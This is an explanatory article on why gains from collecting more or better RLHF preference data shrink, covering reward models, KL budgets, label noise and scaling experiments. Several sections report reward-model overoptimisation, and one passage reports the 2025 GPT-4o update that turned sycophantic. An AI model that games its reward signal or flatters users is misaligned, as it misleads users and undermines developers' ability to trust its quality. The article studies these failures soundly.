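# Diminishing returns from improving preference data collection in RLHF

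## How preference data is collected, and what can be improved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their output. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such comparisons to score responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The method is useful for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, like helpfulness or tone. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the main reasons it works is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

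Developers usually collect comparisons in rounds and try to make each round better than the last, but the gains tend to shrink. This can happen because human judgement has little more to add, or only because one particular way of collecting it has stopped producing improvements. The two causes have different remedies, and telling them apart takes some familiarity with what happens in a round.

### One round on one prompt

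*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. Its recipe is still a good guide to the basic steps. The researchers made up the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" to resemble the requests of OpenAI's customers.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It has normally already trained on example answers written by people, and it samples words partly at random, so it can give different responses to the same prompt. Suppose response A suggests five specific things, such as joining another team's project or calling a former colleague, and response B offers five platitudes about staying positive. An annotator following written instructions picks A, which makes one comparison. The comparison shows only that the annotator preferred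 A to B, and both could still be poor answers.

The next step turns comparisons into scores. A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r, in place of a next word. To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Under it, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is the logistic function, σ, of the difference in their scores:

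P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point for A gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model already scores A one point above B, the career comparison adds a loss of 0.31 and causes a small adjustment. If it scores B one point above A, the loss is 1.31 and the adjustment is nearly three times as large. A comparison therefore changes the reward model very little when the model already predicts the answer with confidence, however much the annotation cost.

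Training the policy needs no annotators at all. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. With nothing to restrain it, this process drifts towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀, and maximise the average of

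r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

over prompts x and the responses y that the current policy π writes. The logarithm measures how much more probable a response has become since the start. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the old one, a standard measure of how far a probability distribution has moved, and β sets the price of moving. If training has made response A ten times as probable as it was, A loses 2.3β from its score.

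After training, the policy generates different responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the reward model, which was trained on pairs from the old policy, then has to score text unlike anything in its training data. To correct this, developers sample new pairs from the new policy, have annotators compare them, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat these steps continuously, although most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

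In the career example, the second round is probably harder than the first. The policy now writes specific suggestions nearly every time, so the annotator must choose between two decent lists rather than reject platitudes. The difference between the lists is smaller, and annotators will disagree about it more often.

### KL budgets, best-of-N and gold reward models

Developers can also constrain the policy with a hard limit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) maximise the reward model's average score while keeping the KL divergence to at most K, the KL budget. A high β and a small K have much the same effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the penalty's effect on real quality was similar to that of stopping training earlier, though they warned that this result might be sensitive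 to their training settings.

There is a simpler way to use a reward model, which skips reinforcement learning entirely. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence this produces has an exact formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of 4 responses gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much two different methods have optimised. It works well for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method.

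Both methods are prone to overoptimisation. The reward model only approximates what people prefer, so if a developer optimises against it hard enough, its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Measuring this with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements, because they would have to assess quality at many points during optimisation.

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels. When they optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score at every step, the gold score rose at first and later declined. Aouad and colleagues used the same design on a larger scale, with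 a gold model of 70 billion parameters, 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

Much of the evidence on the returns from preference data comes from experiments like these, where a single gold reward model labels every comparison by the same standard. Researchers can add random errors to the labels, as Aouad and colleagues did in some runs, but the setup still leaves out any gap between what an annotator picks and what people want. Gao and colleagues name that omission as their main limitation. They add that reward models may resemble one another, which could make a gold model easier to imitate than a person. The gold model's consistency is also useful, because if returns shrink even with perfectly consistent labels, human inconsistency cannot be the whole explanation.

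### Amount, quality and freshness

The process of collecting preference comparisons includes the prompts, the sources of the responses, the annotators, their instructions, the interface, and any later checks and filters. To improve the next round, a developer can change the amount of data, its quality or its freshness.

Counting preference data takes some care, because comparisons from a single prompt are much less useful than the same number from different prompts. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between 4 and 9 responses at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of 9 responses contains 36 comparisons, which overlap heavily because each response appears in 8 of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's comparisons together as one training example.

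A preference label is high quality if it matches what a careful judge would have picked. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, hired without the screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. Annotators can agree because they share a shallow rule, such as picking the longer answer, so high agreement does not establish high quality.

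The instructions given to annotators determine what "better" means. InstructGPT's annotators prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but the researchers told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same annotator could correctly give opposite answers to the same pair under the two sets of instructions, so no amount of data collected under the first set would show which response is better under the second.

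The rating interface also affects the data. Some interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others use an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Lambert notes that developers often reduce the rating to a win or loss before training, which discards how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. He also lists biases that occur with any scale, including preferences for long answers, flattering answers and answers with an appealing opening.

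Filtering preference data after collection removes some of its biases. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) filtered pairs by how much the two responses differed in length or emoji count, so that the reward model would not mistake those features for quality.

Freshness depends on which model wrote the responses that annotators compare. Comparisons are "on-policy" when the current policy wrote both responses. In reinforcement learning proper, the term strictly refers to the latest version of the policy, but Lambert explains that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Unlike the other two, freshness declines as the policy changes, even if the data stays the same. A set of 50,000 careful comparisons remains just as large and careful,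 but the policy may no longer write the kinds of responses it compares.

A related mismatch can do harm even when the labels are good. Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a test suite for reward models, that policies turned out significantly worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's or trained on different prompts. Some of the reward models that scored best on the test suite often failed to improve such a policy. This finding concerns the pairing of reward model and policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons' age, but it is evidence against assuming that any project can reuse an existing preference dataset.

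### Where a plateau appears

Under diminishing returns, each further unit of data or effort adds less than the last but still adds something, so whether to continue depends on whether the gain is worth the cost. At a plateau, further data or effort produces no measurable gain. A plateau under one collection process is by itself weak evidence about human feedback in general, because new instructions or more recent model responses might lead to further gains.

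Improvements from new preference data can be real but too small for a developer's tests to detect. Developers often judge a policy by its win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer its response to another model's. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about five percentage points either way. With 10,000, it is about one. A team that tests on 400 prompts can't reliably detect a gain of two points per round, so it will see a plateau even if those gains are real and would add up. The choice of opponent also matters. Before the public launch of Meta's characters, each new version beat its predecessor in only 50.2% to 52.5% of human comparisons, which suggests almost no progress. Over the same period, the win rate against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh.

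A developer can look for a plateau in the reward model's accuracy, the policy's win rate, or real users' behaviour, but one of these can change without the others.

Accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the reward model orders correctly, is the easiest measure to check. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on annotators whose choices they had been trained on and 69.6% on other annotators. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that higher accuracy does not necessarily produce a better policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also needs the scores to be spread out. A reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving nearly identical scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, which leaves training with almost no signal for improving the policy.

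Razin and colleagues found that the minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises that minimum tenfold. Their sharpest results assume a simplified policy and exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with them. In some of these experiments, a proxy reward model with well-separated scores trained a better policy than the true reward did.

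Malik and colleagues trained policies against reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on their test suite, and the policies all ended up about equally good. A developer in that range could spend a great deal on better comparisons and raise the reward model's score without improving the policy. Conversely, fresh comparisons might make the reward model more accurate on the current policy's responses without raising its test score, because a fixed test set contains old responses.

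Win rates can fail to predict how users will respond, particularly when a reward model does the judging instead of people. According to the reward model, the twelfth version of Meta's characters beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, while successful versions had usually won on 50% to 65%. Nie and colleagues then ran a week-long A/B test that randomly assigned users to the new or old version. Breadth of engagement, roughly how regularly people used the characters, rose by 0.05%, but depth, the amount of use per person who used them, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the reward model. An earlier warning sign was that the same reward model gave the new version a win rate of only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers.

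User behaviour is the closest of these measures to what a product developer cares about, but it can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had generally done well in offline evaluations and that users in small A/B tests seemed to like. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A few expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy and relied on the offline evaluations and A/B tests.

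## What theory predicts about each further comparison

Returns from preference data would shrink even if annotators never made a mistake and developers could measure quality perfectly. Aouad and colleagues show this most clearly, with a theorem that models preference training as a search for the best response in a large pool.

### The best of many draws

In their model, each possible response has a true reward, an independent random draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of these responses suitable answers, each with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses. The policy then picks a suitable response to a new prompt with the help of those comparisons, subject to a KL budget of K relative to a base policy that takes no account of rewards. The base policy earns μ on average. The gain, Δ, is how much more than μ the trained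 policy earns on average, and it obeys this limit:

Δ ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The logarithm is natural, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and M is 300,000 comparisons. Then log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4, so no policy can gain more than 3.6σ, however large its KL budget. Doubling M to 600,000 raises the limit to 3.8σ. With a KL budget of 2 nats, the limit is 2σ for either value of M.

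The proof handles K and M separately. The argument about K starts from the base policy, whose choices are independent of the rewards. Under that policy, a response 4σ above the mean turns up about three times in 100,000. KL divergence limits how much more often any other policy can produce such responses. A general inequality about probability distributions turns this limit into a bound on the gain, which is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

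M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. For every other response, the best available guess at its reward is still μ, so picking one gains nothing on average. Any gain must come from compared responses that suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of those. Even a policy with access to their exact rewards could at best pick the one with the highest reward.

The highest of n Gaussian draws rises very slowly with n. On average it lies 1.5σ above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5σ for 100, 3.2σ for 1,000 and 3.9σ for 10,000. It grows roughly as σ√(2 log n), which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from.

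Returns shrink because very good responses are rare in a fixed pool, so annotators have to look at many more responses to find one that is slightly better. The ceiling in this counting argument would be the same even if annotators recorded the exact reward of every response they looked at, so human error can't cause it.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a simple procedure achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and has annotators compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses. For each prompt, the policy takes a random subset of the suitable responses, small enough to stay within the KL budget, and picks the highest-ranked one. If the labels are noisy, the developer can rank each response by the share of its comparisons that it won, but needs more data for the errors to average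 out.

Based on the theorem, Aouad and colleagues recommend that the KL budget K grow in step with log(pM), or about 0.7 nats for each doubling of the data. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons under a fixed K will eventually stop gaining from them, and could easily mistake the plateau for a problem with the annotators.

### The test with a gold reward model

The formula assumes that responses are independent draws from a bell curve, which real responses are not, so it needs testing. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of their gold model's comparisons. They evaluated each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For every value of M, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N selection reached at any N up to 8,192. In some runs they replaced best-of-N with an idealised form of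 KL-penalised reinforcement learning, which reweights the sampled responses according to their scores.

They fitted curves of the form c + b·f(M) to ten values of M, trying four functions for f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve accounts for, in four of their ten settings.

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
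| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. Log M fits almost as well throughout, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two curves for that reward model in any setting, but √log M fits significantly better for the larger reward models when the labels are exact.

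The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape over this range. Every doubling of the data adds the same amount under log M, while under √log M the last doubling (from 150,000 to 300,000) adds 74% as much as the first (from 600 to 1,200). Which curve is right depends partly on how common outstanding responses are. If the upper tail of the rewards were exponential instead of Gaussian, the highest reward among n draws would grow in proportion to log n. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four of their test prompts. None of the four distributions was exactly Gaussian, and all had their longer tail on the side of the bad responses.

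The experiment's design probably affects the measured returns too. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement must come from the greater variety, and a developer who adds more pairs to the same prompts might gain less. They also used the gold score to find the best N, which no developer could do with real users. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

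### How quickly the curve flattens

If the gain is exactly proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, then doubling M from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the gain by 4.9%, and doubling M from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the gain by 3.0%. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by 40%. To double the gain, a developer would have to raise M to its fourth power, so one starting with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

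These percentages are calculated from the pure form of the law. The curves that Aouad and colleagues fitted also have an intercept, so the percentages in their experiments will differ. But the intercept cancels out when we compare one increase with another. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons adds 78% as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and it takes 100 times as many new comparisons, so each new comparison adds about 1/128 as much.

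The curve never becomes completely flat, but a team whose tests can't detect a gain of 3% would still see a plateau.

### Why cleaner labels also run out

If more labels help so little, a developer might try to get more accurate ones. Suppose each label is correct with probability q and errors are independent. If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the expected average is 2q − 1. The average of n labels varies randomly by roughly 1/√n, so the number of labels needed for 2q − 1 to exceed this variation by a given factor is proportional to 1/(2q − 1)².

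*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a similar result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. If random errors flip a share ε of the labels, the paper's corrected version of DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO with clean labels to guarantee the same quality. Since ε is 1 − q, this factor equals 1/(2q − 1)², the same as the earlier expression.

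At a label accuracy of q = 0.6, a developer needs 25 times as many labels as with perfect ones. The multiple falls to 6.3 at 0.7, 2.8 at 0.8, and 1.6 at 0.9. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% is therefore equivalent to collecting four times as much data, but raising it from 90% to 100% is equivalent to collecting only 1.6 times as much.

When annotators are right 75% of the time (q = 0.75), perfect labels are worth at most about four times the data. Under the pure √log M law, quadrupling the data from 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by 5.8%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If their errors were independent, each was right about 84% of the time, which puts the limit at 2.2 times the data. These multiples are rough because the calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators mostly err on close pairs,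 where a mistake does less harm.

Developers can also make up for random errors without buying better labels. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of its 10,000 training comparisons at random. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 out of 1 with clean labels and 0.88 with the flipped ones. A version of DPO that corrects for the error rate reached 0.99 with the flipped labels. Applying the same correction to a reward model used with PPO raised the result from 0.78 to 0.94. The task was easy and the error rate was known, so the recovery would probably be less complete in practice.

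All of this assumes the errors are random. If annotators share a bias, q can fall below one half for the pairs it affects, and more labels per pair then make the majority label less accurate. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a long, padded answer to a short, better one. A single label is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. A reward model trained on enough of these labels will confidently score padded answers higher. The remedy is to change the instructions, the annotators or the pairs, because more comparisons from the same process would repeat the mistake.

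### How label noise hides progress

Noise also affects the comparisons that a developer holds back to test the reward model. Let a be the reward model's true accuracy, and let q again be the probability that a label is right. The reward model agrees with a test label when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

At q = 0.75, a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65%, and one with 90% scores 70%. The second model makes half as many errors but scores only five points higher. A perfect reward model would score 75%, so a developer whose model has stalled at 74% may have almost nothing left to gain, even though the model still appears to get about a quarter of the test comparisons wrong.

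The smaller difference is also harder to detect. If the developer tests the two reward models on separate samples, detecting the rise from 65% to 70% takes seven times as many comparisons as detecting a rise from 80% to 90% on perfect labels. The developer may therefore do better to spend part of the budget for cleaner labels on the test set, where a few thousand carefully checked comparisons could reveal progress that is hard to detect with noisy ones.

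The formula fails if the reward model and the test labels share a bias. A reward model that has learned the annotators' preference for long answers will match their labels on pairs they got wrong for that reason, so its measured accuracy can rise while its true accuracy falls.

### The information in one comparison

How much a comparison contributes also depends on which two responses the annotator reads. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the response. In practice, these features are the numbers that go into the reward model's final layer. If φ(A) and φ(B) are the lists of features and P is the probability that the annotator picks A, the information about the weights is

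(φ(A) − φ(B)) (φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ · P(1 − P)

With a single feature, the part before the dot is the squared difference between the two responses. P(1 − P) measures how uncertain the annotator's answer is and is largest when P is 50%. The table works this out for one feature with a weight of 1.

| Difference between responses | P | P(1 − P) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | 0.002 |
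| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 |

A comparison gives little information when the difference between the two alternatives is very large or very small. When it is very large, the answer is predictable. Shen and colleagues liken this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows very little about how good either player is. When the difference is very small, there is hardly anything to judge. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that comparing two identical alternatives gives no information.

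Training tends to make the differences smaller, as in the second round of the career example, where both responses are lists of specific suggestions. If the difference falls from 1 to 0.5, the information in a comparison drops by 70%. If it falls to 0.1, the developer needs about 80 comparisons to learn as much as from one at a difference of 1. Annotators may work as carefully as before, and probably more slowly, since close pairs are harder to judge.

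Real responses have many features, so two can be equally good and still very different. One list of career ideas might be practical and blunt, and the other vaguer but more encouraging. Such pairs are especially useful because their features differ a lot while the annotator's choice remains uncertain. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) similarly shows that when texts are ranked under a Bradley–Terry model, comparisons between those of similar quality should be the most informative. For training a reward model, the texts also need to differ in content.

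If annotators split evenly on most pairs, a developer can't tell from the split alone whether the comparisons are worth paying for. The annotators may be weighing practicality against warmth, in which case the comparisons are very informative, or they may be choosing at random between near-duplicates. Reading a sample of the pairs would usually show which is happening.

Generating responses is cheap but labelling them is not, so a developer can also generate many responses to each prompt and pay for labels only on the most useful pairs. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) analyse this approach for DPO, with the developer choosing all the pairs before any labels arrive. They prove that the choice of pairs affects the final policy through a single information matrix, which reflects how well the comparisons determine the parameters that matter for the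 policy's performance. In their experiments, using this matrix to choose pairs consistently gave better results than common rules of thumb with the same number of labels. But if all the responses to a prompt are nearly the same, the developer has only poor pairs to choose from.

### Coverage

The pool model treats every reward as a separate draw, so a comparison between two responses gives no information about any third response. In practice, reward models generalise. If annotators prefer specific career advice to platitudes, a reward model trained on their choices will probably also score specific advice about moving house above platitudes. The theorem accounts for this generalisation only through p, the chance that a compared response also suits a new prompt, which is a crude approximation.

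*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) models the reward as a weighted sum of d known features, so the comparisons only have to determine d weights. With n comparisons, a suitably cautious method produces a policy whose average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order √(d/n). The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

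This model has a fixed ceiling, the reward of the best policy, whereas the gain in the pool model grows indefinitely but extremely slowly. Returns diminish in both. If the shortfall is proportional to 1/√n and is 0.10 with 10,000 comparisons, it will be 0.05 with 40,000 and 0.025 with 160,000. On average, each comparison added in the second expansion reduces the shortfall by an eighth as much as each one added in the first.

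The guarantee depends on coverage, which means that the compared responses must vary in the features that distinguish the best policy's responses. Suppose the best reply to the career prompt would begin by asking what the person used to enjoy about their job, but none of the compared responses contains a question. The comparisons then provide no evidence about whether asking is a good idea. Another 100,000 comparisons between lists of suggestions would make the estimate of a good list's value more precise, but the policy would still not learn to ask.

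Poor coverage can also prevent more comparisons from eliminating the shortfall. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which fitting a reward model in the usual way and then picking the highest-scoring response leaves an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. Rarely compared responses have large errors in their scores, so a policy that always picks the top score will sometimes pick a response only because its score is too high. Marking down poorly covered responses avoids this, and the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover.

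If poor coverage has caused a plateau, the same annotators could produce useful comparisons again once the developer shows them different responses.

### Pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards

The theorem of Aouad and colleagues assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about the rewards. This assumption fits a first round of data collection well but not later rounds, because the policy that generates the new responses has already been trained on the earlier labels. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work. Others have begun to analyse it, including Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, and Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*.

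Within the pool model, choosing pairs based on earlier labels probably wouldn't change the overall conclusion. A response not yet compared is still a fresh draw with mean μ, whatever the earlier labels were, so the counting argument still seems to hold. With 300,000 error-free comparisons, a knockout tournament would find the best of 300,001 responses, whereas comparing every pair would rank only 774. But the logarithm limits the benefit of searching so many more.

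New rounds could help much more by changing the pool of responses. If the retrained policy writes better responses on average, the next search starts from a higher μ. If its responses have also become more alike, σ is smaller, and so is the gain from the same number of comparisons. The theorem takes both quantities as given, so it can't predict how much a series of rounds will improve the policy.

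## Experiments that vary the amount of data

Researchers have tested preference data in amounts from a few hundred comparisons to 15 million, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that every doubling of the data improved the reward model, others found that a tenth of a dataset was nearly as good as the whole, and one team's policy got worse with more data. The results differ partly because some experiments added comparisons, which train the reward model, while others added only prompts for policy training, which provide no new information about what people prefer.

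### The first 65,000 comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) made an early estimate of how a reward model's accuracy grows with the amount of data, which later work still quotes. They hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and collected about 65,000 comparisons. They trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of these comparisons, and measured how often each model predicted the preferred summary in held-out pairs. Doubling the data raised this accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

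Increasing the data eightfold, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, improved accuracy by a little over three points. The first doubling added 8,000 comparisons and the third added 32,000 for about the same gain, so each comparison added in the third improved accuracy about a quarter as much. Doubling the model size improved accuracy by 1.8 points, and at that rate, replacing a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters with one of 6.7 billion would add about four points without any new labels.

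The 1.1-point rate can't be assumed to hold beyond 64,000 comparisons, where the experiment ended. It must eventually fall, because even a perfect reward model would not match every label. The hired annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. The experiment measured only the reward model, so it doesn't show how much the summaries would have improved.

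Gao and colleagues tested smaller datasets labelled by their gold reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them hardly raised the gold score. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. A developer who runs a pilot with 1,000 comparisons could therefore conclude that the data is useless when the problem is that there is too little of it.

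The improvement came from the new comparisons, not from the extra training that a larger dataset brings. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on the same comparisons four times over, the gold score did not change. Training once on four times as many comparisons produced a substantially higher score.

They also measured how the amount of data affects overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the curve

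R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α determines how fast the score rises at first and β how soon overoptimisation takes over. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), so halving β would double the best achievable score. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. But α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, so the experiment doesn't yield a dependable formula for how many comparisons a given improvement requires. The main tests of data size also used a very small reward model, with 12 million parameters.

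Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and the amount of data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer can use a larger reward model in place of some annotation. The accuracy figures from Stiennon and colleagues also suggest this.

In these experiments, the returns from more data diminish smoothly rather than stopping suddenly, as they do under the √log M law of Aouad and colleagues.

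### Why a tenth of a dataset can seem sufficient

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public datasets of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 examples. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and LMSYS comes from the Chatbot Arena website. In UltraFeedback, models wrote both the responses and the labels. The researchers trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasing amounts of each dataset, but did not train any policies.

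On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gain from more data depended heavily on the dataset. SafeRLHF gave the largest average gain, 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling of the data, depending on the model. Models reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10% to 25% of the examples in HH-RLHF, but needed at least half of those in SafeRLHF. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones.

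Reaching 95% of the final accuracy with a tenth of the data does not necessarily indicate a plateau, because it is compatible with the steady gains that Stiennon and colleagues measured. Suppose a reward model ends at 70% accuracy and has gained 1.1 points with each doubling of the data. With an eighth of the data, three doublings earlier, it would have scored 66.7%, which is 95% of 70%. Since guessing would score 50%, the missing 3.3 points are about a sixth of the model's 20-point gain over guessing. Whether they justify spending the other seven-eighths of the annotation budget depends on the application.

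The results were different on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, whose prompts cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. For most datasets and most categories, adding examples did not improve results, and sometimes it made them worse. On this benchmark, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen, Sharma and Qin do not name the category, but it was probably safety, where SafeRLHF was the best dataset at every size. HH-RLHF was the best for reasoning at every size. The comparison is good evidence that relevant data can beat a much larger amount of less relevant data, but it does little to show that 10,000 examples are enough for a general-purpose reward model.

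Gains from adding more HH-RLHF data may level off early because the dataset contains many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, and near-identical responses give a reward model little to learn from. To test the effect of similarity, the researchers trained reward models only on pairs of responses that a sentence-embedding model rated as clearly different, and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The selected pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Either similarity matters less for large reward models, or embeddings are too crude a way to measure it.

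### New prompts and new responses

A developer with a budget for a fixed number of labels can use many prompts with few responses each, or few prompts with many responses each. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared the two options in *Does RLHF Scale?*, a study at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI that trained more than 20 models of 9 to 200 billion parameters.

One study used a training set of 11,000 mathematics questions. The first series of experiments kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. The second kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting with an eighth of them. Both series start at 55,000 examples, so they can be compared at equal size. The reward models trained on this data then picked the best of 4 or 64 answers that a 9-billion-parameter model had written to each new problem.

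Adding questions and adding solutions per question both improved performance, but adding questions consistently helped more, and its advantage was greater when the reward model had 64 answers to choose from. Performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. New questions probably helped more because they add new mistakes to the training data, while another solution to an existing question repeats mistakes already there.

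The labels in this test recorded whether a solution was correct, so they had none of the disagreement found in human comparisons. The nearly linear growth may therefore not carry over to qualities like tone. The advantage of new prompts is more likely to carry over, since it depends on the reward model having to generalise to questions outside its training set.

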